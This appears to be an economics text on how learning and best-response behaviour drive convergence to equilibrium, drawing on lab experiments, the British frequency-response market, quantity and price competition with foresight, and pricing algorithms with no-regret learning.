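Many learning rules converge in supermodular games, where a higher action by one player encourages higher actions by the others. But theory doesn't establish whether people converge much less well in a game that is just short of supermodular. Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested this in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* by changing one parameter of a game while keeping its equilibrium the same.

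In their game, player 1's production harms player 2. Each player names a price between 0 and 40. Player 2 receives player 1's price as compensation for each unit produced, and player 1 pays player 2's price as a tax on each unit. Player 1 then decides how much to produce. Both players also pay a penalty if their prices differ. In equilibrium, both prices are 16. The experiment involved 324 students, who met a new randomly chosen partner in each of 60 rounds.

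Player 1's best response is always to match player 2's price. If p₁ is player 1's price and β is the weight on player 2's penalty, player 2's best response is

[(β − 20)p₁ + 960]/(β + 40).

When β is below 20, player 2 wants to lower its price if player 1 raises its own. When β is 20, player 2's best price is 16 whatever player 1 does. The game is supermodular when β is 20 or more. The table shows player 2's choices in the last 20 rounds, with the weight on player 1's penalty held at 20.

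| β | Change in player 2's best price when p₁ rises by 1 | Share choosing 16 | Share choosing 15, 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 6% | 30% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 20% | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 28% | 58% |
| 40 | +0.25 | 32% | 65% |

Raising β from 0 to 18 greatly improved convergence, even though the game was still not supermodular. Chen and Gazzale found no significant difference in the final level of convergence among β values of 18, 20 and 40, although player 2 learned somewhat more slowly at 18 in the early rounds. Games that are almost supermodular can therefore converge about as well as supermodular games.

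In theory, best-response dynamics converge at all four values of β. Even when β is 0, errors halve every two rounds if both players respond fully. The theory therefore doesn't explain why so few people reached equilibrium in the first version of the game.

A higher β also makes mistakes more expensive, so supermodularity may not explain all of the improvement. If player 1 charges 16, a player 2 who charges 17 loses 40 points when β is 0 and 58 when it is 18. At the experiment's exchange rate, these losses are about 0.9 and 1.4 cents. Chen and Gazzale also doubled the weight on player 1's penalty, which raises the cost of player 1's mistakes without making the game any closer to supermodular. This had weaker and less consistent effects than raising β.

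The researchers then tested how well three learning models predicted play in sessions not used to fit them. All three predicted better than a model in which everyone always plays the equilibrium. In the most accurate one, players keep a running estimate of what each price earns and choose the price with the highest estimate, with some random variation. These players don't predict their partner's next price, so people can approach equilibrium without best-responding to a forecast.

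### A new market for British power stations

Britain's electricity grid has to stay close to a frequency of 50 hertz. When supply and demand differ, the grid operator can have power stations adjust their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Until November 2005, generators had to provide it at a fixed price. They then began to compete by submitting a price for each generating unit once a month, which applied throughout the following month.

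In *Just starting out*, Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017) followed the market's first six years. The firms had provided the service before, so they had a good idea of their own costs. But they didn't know how their rivals would bid or how strongly the operator, National Grid, would react to prices. They could learn about both, because National Grid regularly published every unit's bids and sales.

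Demand and the number of active power stations were fairly stable until mid-2009, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute most of the changes in bids before then to learning. They divide the six years into three phases.

| Phase | Average price per megawatt-hour | Units changing their bid each month | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2005 – Feb 2007 | Rose from £3.10 to £7.20 | 40% | £1 to £3 |
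| Mar 2007 – May 2009 | Fell to £4.80 | 30% | About £1 |
| Jun 2009 – Oct 2011 | Stayed between £4.30 and £5.10 | 30% | About £0.50 |

In the first phase, some firms experimented, others followed their rivals, and others left their bids alone for months. A manager at Drax, the largest supplier, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax raised its bids sharply in late 2006 and early 2007. Two other stations, Seabank and Barking, had initially bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market. They now cut their bids and took business from Drax, which then lowered its bids too.

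At the end of 2007, Drax tried a higher bid for exactly two months. None of its rivals followed, and it lowered the bid. By mid-2009, after about 42 months, bids were close together and no longer followed a trend.

Firms seem to have retained what they learned when the market later changed. In July 2010, National Grid almost doubled its purchases of a similar service under separate long-term contracts. Doraszelski and colleagues measured how far firms were each month from meeting the condition for maximum profit. After the change, the spread of these errors was still about a tenth of what it had been in the first two phases.

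### Predicting the bids

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated demand and each unit's costs, then calculated what firms would bid under different assumptions about their expectations, to compare learning with equilibrium. In the simplest learning model, firms best-respond to their rivals' latest bids. In others, they respond to a range of past bids, weighting recent months more heavily or all months equally. Firms also use past sales to estimate how sensitive National Grid is to price.

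The table shows the average error in predicting the market price one month ahead, in pounds per megawatt-hour. In the learning models, firms estimate price sensitivity, while the equilibrium model assumes that they know demand.

| What firms respond to | Mar 2007 – May 2009 | Jun 2009 – Oct 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' latest bids | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Past bids, with more weight on recent ones | 0.27 | 0.15 |
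| All past bids equally | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Equilibrium | 0.53 | 0.17 |

While prices were falling, best responses to recent bids predicted the market price about twice as well as equilibrium did. The equilibrium prediction depends only on demand and costs, which changed little, so it couldn't account for the long decline in prices. Once the market had settled, the two approaches predicted prices about equally well.

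Doraszelski and colleagues tested how well the best-response model could predict prices years ahead, as economists often want to do. They started the model in March 2007 and fed it its own predictions instead of the actual bids. Its average error over the next 27 months was only £0.31. The error rose to £0.50 when the model assumed that firms knew demand from the start, so learning about demand was an important part of the process.

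The models are less accurate for individual units. In the falling-price phase, the typical error in a unit's bid, with larger-selling units counted more heavily, was about £1.10 with best responses and £1.20 with equilibrium. Much of the advantage in predicting the market price therefore comes from errors that cancel out across units. It is also unclear exactly how much weight firms gave to older bids, because models with quite different weights fitted almost equally well.

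The comparison leaves out the first phase, when firms experimented in ways none of the models could explain. Best responses therefore describe how firms lowered their prices from the peak, but not how prices reached it.

The good fit of equilibrium in the last phase is also less impressive because Doraszelski and colleagues inferred costs from the bids in that phase, assuming that firms made no systematic errors in judging what would maximize profit. Inferring costs this way helps the equilibrium model fit the same bids. The estimated costs are at least plausible, averaging £1.40 per megawatt-hour, a little below the old regulated price of about £1.70.

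### Why firms were slow to adjust

Firms could change their bids every month, but most changed them far less often. Among the ten largest, the number of months with any change ranged from 9 to 57 out of 72. Drax changed its bids in 23 months, and RWE in only 15.

These delays cost the firms little. Doraszelski and colleagues calculated the best bid each firm could have made if it had known its rivals' bids and the month's demand in advance. Most firms' bids were 15% to 20% away from this ideal, but their lost profits were only 0.5% to 8% of what they earned. RWE lost about £768,000 over six years, perhaps too little to justify hiring someone to manage its bids.

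Profit changes little near its peak, so a firm has little reason to correct a small error and may not notice it. But each firm's ideal bid depends on its rivals' bids, and many small errors can keep a market away from equilibrium. Larger losses didn't make firms significantly more likely to change their bids. When firms did change their bids, most moved towards the ideal bid more often than away from it, much like the subjects in the four-firm experiment.

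### Fast buyers and slow sellers

Ren and colleagues give days or weeks for users' decisions and months or years for prices as example timescales, but they don't measure either. The quantity-choice experiments can't test these timescales because a computer plays the buyers and reacts immediately.

The British market also had an unusually fast buyer. National Grid used software to choose between power stations in real time, while the stations' bids were fixed for a month, so it reacted to each set of bids long before any firm could change its own. Although this gave the firms clear results to learn from, they still took about 42 months to settle.

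At the average rates in the table of phases, a unit changed its bid only about 14 times in the 42 months before the market settled. A mobile operator that changed its price every six months would take seven years to make 14 changes, and one that changed it every two years would take 28 years.

These comparisons are rough, because the British market had many more firms and they spent part of the time experimenting. But the operators in the earlier mobile example get close to equilibrium in five rounds because they know demand and respond exactly, so real operators might need more rounds.

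### How often users decide, and how long they take to settle

Users, like the British generators, may reconsider their choices much less often than they could. Someone on a monthly phone plan can leave every month, but may think about leaving only once every few years.

The table shows how much difference this makes. It gives the share of users who have reconsidered at least once since a price change, assuming that a random fraction of users reconsider each month.

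| Users reconsidering each month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Months until 99% have reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 7 |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 44 |
| 4% | 22% | 39% | 62% | 113 |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 459 |

An operator that reviews its price twice a year can treat users as settled if half of them reconsider each month, but if only 4% do, most won't have reacted by the next review.

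Fixed contracts produce a different pattern, because everyone can leave within a fixed period instead of some people waiting much longer. If every user has a 24-month contract and the end dates are spread evenly, about 4% of users can leave each month. A quarter have had the chance after six months, and all of them have after two years. An operator that changed its price every year would make each change when only half of users had been free to leave since the previous one.

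Long contracts also conflict with Ren and colleagues' assumption that all of an operator's subscribers pay the same price. If a price change applies only to new contracts, an operator has customers on several prices at once, and its revenue depends on when they signed up. Its market share and current price are then not enough to calculate its best response.

When users are slow to reconsider, an operator can also misjudge demand, as the monopolist in the earlier example did by measuring it too soon. If 4% of users reconsidered each month and the monopolist measured demand six months after each price change, it would end up charging about 0.82 and earning revenue of 0.15, compared with 0.25 at the best price. If it waited a full year, it would charge 0.72 and earn 0.20.

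## Would a firm that foresees its rivals' reactions keep best-responding?

A firm that best-responds treats its rivals' latest choices as fixed, although it sees them change after each of its own moves. If it learned from this, it could often earn more by choosing differently. Mailath (1998) distinguishes two kinds of naivety in populations of players who adapt to each other. Players don't believe that their own choices affect what their opponents do later, and they usually overlook that their opponents are adjusting too. A firm can correct either mistake without correcting the other, and the results are very different.

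### The gain from holding output at one half

In the linear two-firm market, a firm that anticipates its rival's reaction does best by producing 1/2. If it keeps producing q, its rival's output and the price both become (1 − q)/2, so it earns q(1 − q)/2 per period. Producing 1/2 therefore earns it 1/8, compared with 1/9 at the Nash equilibrium, while its rival earns only 1/16.

The firm has to give up some profit first. If both firms start with an output of 1/3 and one raises its output to 1/2, the price falls to 1/6 and that firm earns 1/12 until the rival reacts. Compared with staying at 1/3, it loses 1/36 in that period and gains 1/72 in each later one, so it breaks even after two more periods.

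A firm can do even better by varying its output. *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response* (Schipper, 2019) describes an experiment in which a participant played 40 rounds of a quantity game against a computer that best-responded with some noise. The participant repeated a cycle of four outputs worth an average of 1,520 points per round. The equilibrium was worth 1,296 points per round, the best constant output 1,458, and the best possible cycle 1,522.

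The table applies the same cycle to the linear market, without the noise.

| Step | Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.306 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.228 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.140 | 0.090 |
| Average | | | | 0.133 | 0.037 |

The firm first floods the market, which leads its rival to shut down. It then has the market to itself for a period and cuts its output as the rival returns. This works because the price can't fall below zero, so flooding the market costs the firm no more than one period's profit.

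### Reasons to ignore the reaction

Economists sometimes defend short-sighted behaviour by assuming that each player is too small to influence the others. This is reasonable for mobile users, since no operator changes its price because one subscriber leaves, but a firm with many rivals can still gain by anticipating their reactions. If n firms share the linear market and all but one best-respond until they settle, the remaining firm does best by producing 1/2. It then earns 1/(4n), instead of the 1/(n + 1)² it would earn by best-responding too. That is 12.5% more with two firms, 56% more with four and three times as much with ten. The more rivals a firm has, the more of its extra output they offset by cutting their own, so the price falls less. A firm is too small to lead when it lacks the capacity to expand.

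An impatient firm has less to gain. Suppose it values a profit one period from now at a fraction δ of the same profit today. Starting from equilibrium, a permanent jump to 1/2 pays only if δ is above 2/3. But a smaller increase pays at any δ above zero, because a slight departure from the best response costs almost nothing. The best constant output is

(4 − δ)/(6(2 − δ)),

which is 0.389 when δ is 0.5 and raises the value of the firm's profits by about 2%. Impatience therefore makes best-responding a good approximation only if the firm cares very little about the next period. Such a firm would also have little reason to learn the demand curve, because trial prices and outputs often cost profit now and bring better decisions later.

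Infrequent changes have a similar effect, since they delay the rival's reaction. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.83 if firms change their outputs every two years. A firm's best constant output is then 0.45, which is worth 7% more than staying at equilibrium. δ would fall to 0.1 only if the firms waited about 24 years between changes. Infrequent changes also give a firm fewer chances to learn. It can measure demand well at each price because users have time to settle, but it may see only a handful of prices before its technology is obsolete.

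A firm that doesn't know how its rivals will react can learn by watching them, even though it can't see their costs. Schipper notes that a manipulator may be able to observe its opponent's best responses without knowing the opponent's payoffs. In the linear market, a firm can work out its rival's whole response line after changing its output twice. A firm that knows the demand curve, which nobody can observe directly, would probably also notice a pattern in its rival's published prices or sales.

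A firm may exploit its rival's reactions without knowing it has a rival. Suppose it raises its output by 0.1 to measure demand. The price falls by 0.1, then recovers by 0.05 when the rival cuts back. If the firm measures only the final effect, it concludes that each extra unit lowers the price by 1/2. It then expands until the price equals half its output, which happens at an output of 1/2. To find its true best response, it would have to measure after users had settled but before its rival reacted.

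If both firms measured demand this late and kept repeating the exercise, each would find the price less and less sensitive to its output. Their estimates would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, their outputs would rise towards 1/2 each, and the price would approach zero.

Ignorance is therefore the weakest of these defences, because the firms are assumed to know enough to best-respond. *Best-Response Mechanisms* identifies a class of games in which a player should repeatedly best-respond if its opponents do, including models of the protocols that route internet traffic and control congestion. The linear market isn't in this class, since a firm earns more by holding its output at 1/2 than by best-responding.

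### Forecasting what rivals will do next

Suppose firms correct only the second of the two mistakes Mailath describes. Each firm then forecasts how its rivals will adjust next and best-responds to that forecast, but it still ignores any effect of its new choice on their later moves.

In the linear two-firm market, a firm that has just produced q₁ expects its rival to move to (1 − q₁)/2, so it chooses (1 + q₁)/4. If both firms do this from a start of zero, they each produce 0.25, then 0.3125, then 0.328, approaching the equilibrium of 1/3 from below. Each step removes three-quarters of the remaining gap, whereas an ordinary best response overshoots the equilibrium and leaves a gap half as large.

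*Market Dynamics of Best-Response with Lookahead* (Dvijotham, Rabani and Schulman, 2018) proves a much more general result for a market in which each seller sets the price of one good and buyers divide fixed budgets among the goods. Buyers react instantly, and a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. A seller may assume that the others will keep their prices unchanged, that they will best-respond, or that they will best-respond to forecasts of their own. Sellers' assumptions can conflict with one another and change every round. Prices still converge exponentially fast to the market's only equilibrium. Sellers can also revise their prices at different times, as long as they all keep revising.

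Two properties of the sellers' responses produce this result. When other prices rise, a seller's best price doesn't fall. When all prices rise by some percentage, its best price rises by a smaller percentage. So if one set of prices is at most 10% above another, the best responses to the two sets are less than 10% apart. Forecasting applies the same kind of response several times, which preserves both properties. Dvijotham and colleagues measure distance by the largest percentage gap between prices, and by that measure every round is a contraction.

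Forecasting of this kind doesn't change the equilibrium, because firms at equilibrium correctly predict that nobody will move. It also doesn't stabilise a market in which best responses overshoot. If four firms in the linear market each start with an output of 0.25 and forecast one move ahead, their outputs rise to 0.3125, then 0.453, then 0.5. They stay at 0.5 with a price of zero, because each expects the other three to shut down in the next period.

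### Choosing with the reaction in mind

Suppose each firm allows for the effect of its output on its rival's next choice. Two firms take turns choosing output, and each holds its choice, q, for two periods. In the first period the firm faces its rival's old output, r, and in the second it expects the rival to best-respond to q. Its total profit is q(1 − q − r) + q(1 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 1/2 − r/3.

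If both firms follow this rule, they settle at 3/8 each. The table shows a firm's profit per period once outputs have settled.

| | Rival best-responds | Rival looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Firm best-responds | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| Firm looks ahead | 0.120 | 0.094 |

A firm earns more by looking ahead, whatever its rival does, but both firms earn less when both look ahead than when neither does. Buyers gain more than the firms lose. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) also finds that when two firms take turns choosing quantities, foresight raises the combined surplus of buyers and firms, which is highest when firms look two moves ahead.

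A firm can commit to a larger output by giving its manager a goal other than profit. *Beyond Myopic Best Response (in Cournot Competition)* (Fiat, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2011) models firms whose boards tell their managers to maximise either profit or revenue. A manager who maximises revenue ignores production costs and so produces more. Each board chooses its manager's goal knowing that the managers will then reach the Cournot equilibrium for the goals they have been set.

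In their example, two oil companies have unit costs of 0.5 and 0.3 and face a price of 1 minus total output. If both maximise profit, the price is 0.6 and the lower-cost company makes a profit of 0.09. If the lower-cost company maximises revenue instead, it raises its output from 0.3 to 0.5. The price drops to 0.5, the rival stops producing because it can no longer make a profit, and the lower-cost company's profit rises to 0.10.

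Fiat and colleagues prove that when boards revise their goals one at a time, each choosing its best response, they always reach an equilibrium. With m firms, they need at most 2m changes if they revise in a suitable order. The proof assumes that outputs reach equilibrium after every change of goal, which is another case of timescale separation. It therefore doesn't explain how managers reach that equilibrium or resolve the instability of quantity competition with four or more firms.

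The resulting price is between half the Cournot price and the full Cournot price, but profits can fall by much more than half. With ten firms that each have a unit cost of 0.09, every board chooses revenue as its firm's objective, the price falls from 0.173 to 0.091, and each firm's profit drops by a factor of 83.

Limited information can add to this pressure. In work by Riordan that Fiat and colleagues cite, firms see only the price they receive. Each firm has a reason to produce more, because its rivals may mistake the resulting drop in price for weak demand and cut their output.

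### When one firm reprices faster

In the cases so far, foresight lowers prices because a firm that expands makes its rivals cut back. When firms compete on price, a firm that raises its price encourages its rivals to raise theirs, so foresight pushes prices up. A firm can take advantage of this if it changes its price less often than its rivals.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large US online retailers: Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. For the 2021 version of the paper, they collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine between April 2018 and October 2019. They don't reveal which retailer is which. The table compares prices for identical products.

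| Retailer | When it can change prices | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher |

The fast retailers seem to watch the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 0.8 more times than usual (a 13% increase), and B 0.3 more times (34%). Brown and MacKay compared the same products in weeks when D didn't change its price, which makes it less likely that all three were reacting to the same news.

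They explain the price differences with a model in which the faster firm always best-responds and the slower firm knows it. Suppose each of two firms sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If the slow firm charges p, the fast firm's best response is to charge (1 + p)/2. The slow firm can't change its price until the next period, so it trades off its profit before and after the fast firm reacts.

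| Share of sales made after the fast firm reacts | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| All | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.563 |

The fast firm keeps best-responding and undercuts the slow one. Both earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, but the fast firm earns the most, so it has no reason to stop. The slow firm gives up its best response. If it also became fast, prices would return to 1, so in the middle case it would pay up to 8% of its equilibrium profit to stay slow.

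Firms can pay to react faster to their rivals. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a company that charges sellers $249 a month for software that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds, and $79 a month for software that reprices hourly.

To estimate the effect on prices, Brown and MacKay fitted a demand model to the five retailers' relative prices and market shares, using Google searches as a guide to shares. They then calculated what the retailers would charge if they all set prices simultaneously. With the actual differences in speed, average prices were 5.2% higher than in the simultaneous case, profits were 9.6% higher, and consumers were about 4% worse off.

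This estimate depends on the model being right, because nobody observed the same retailers setting prices simultaneously. The model assumes that all five have the same costs and that the faster ones best-respond to the slower ones. The data show that A and B react to D, often after a day or more, but not that their new prices are best responses. Slow retailers might also charge more because their customers are less sensitive to price. The model allows for such differences, and in it they account for most of the high prices at D and E, while differences in speed raise those two retailers' prices by less than 2%.

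If both firms can commit to automatic rules, they can reach even higher prices. In the two-firm example, suppose each firm always charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.50, which maximises their joint profit, and neither can gain by charging anything else while the other follows its rule. Neither rule involves a threat or depends on past behaviour. Brown and MacKay also show that two firms choosing such rules would not both choose to best-respond, because either could do better by fixing its price and letting the other react.

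Prices set by simple rules don't always settle. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon who priced the same book based on each other's prices. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

### Programs that learn what to charge

Some pricing programs learn from past profits without forecasting rivals' reactions. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which of these programs push prices down when they compete to sell identical products and the cheapest firm makes every sale. The paper classifies programs by regret, the extra profit a firm could have earned by pricing differently. A program has no external regret if, in the long run, no single fixed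 price would have earned more. It has no swap regret if, in the long run, it also couldn't have earned more by consistently replacing one price with another, such as charging 0.49 every time it charged 0.50.

For example, suppose buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 1, and production costs nothing. Two firms use pricing programs that always charge the same price, but that price varies. For any p between 0.3 and 1, it is at least p with probability 0.3/p. The price averages 0.66 and the firms split the sales equally, so each earns 0.33 on average. A firm that switched to a fixed price of p would sell only when its rival charged at least as much, so it would earn no more than p × 0.3/p = 0.3 on average. Neither program therefore has external regret. But a firm that slightly lowered each price its program charges would make every sale and earn almost 0.66 on average, so both programs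 have swap regret.

Maiti and colleagues prove that some pairs of programs without external regret can keep prices high under any demand curve. They also prove that prices fall to about cost when two competing firms both use programs without swap regret. With three or more firms, it is enough for two of them to use such programs. The highest profits possible without external regret shrink quickly as firms are added, and in numerical tests they were negligible with more than five firms.

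These results show which prices are possible, but some programs without external regret also avoid other kinds of regret, which can rule out high prices. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) examines programs that repeatedly adjust their choices in the direction that raises profit. These programs avoid external regret and some other kinds, though they can still have swap regret. The paper uses the extra guarantees to prove that the programs reach Nash prices if at least two firms share the lowest cost and profit is a strictly concave function of price.

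Another group of programs, called "mean-based", rarely chooses a price whose average past profit is clearly below that of another price. Earlier work shows that these programs end up at or near the Nash equilibrium in many models of price competition. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) proves a limit on their speed when they see only the profit from the price they charged. After t periods, they cannot reliably act on differences in average profit smaller than order 1/√t. Leaving constants aside, a program would need about 10,000 periods to act on differences of 1% of the maximum profit. That is 14 months for a retailer that changes its prices every hour, and 190 years for one that does so every week.

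A rival with foresight can exploit these programs much as it can exploit a firm that best-responds. Durmann and Kleber describe an auctioneer who keeps prices low until a program has learned to bid aggressively, then raises them. The program keeps bidding because its average past profit is still high. They note that in price competition, the program and the player exploiting it can sometimes both gain.
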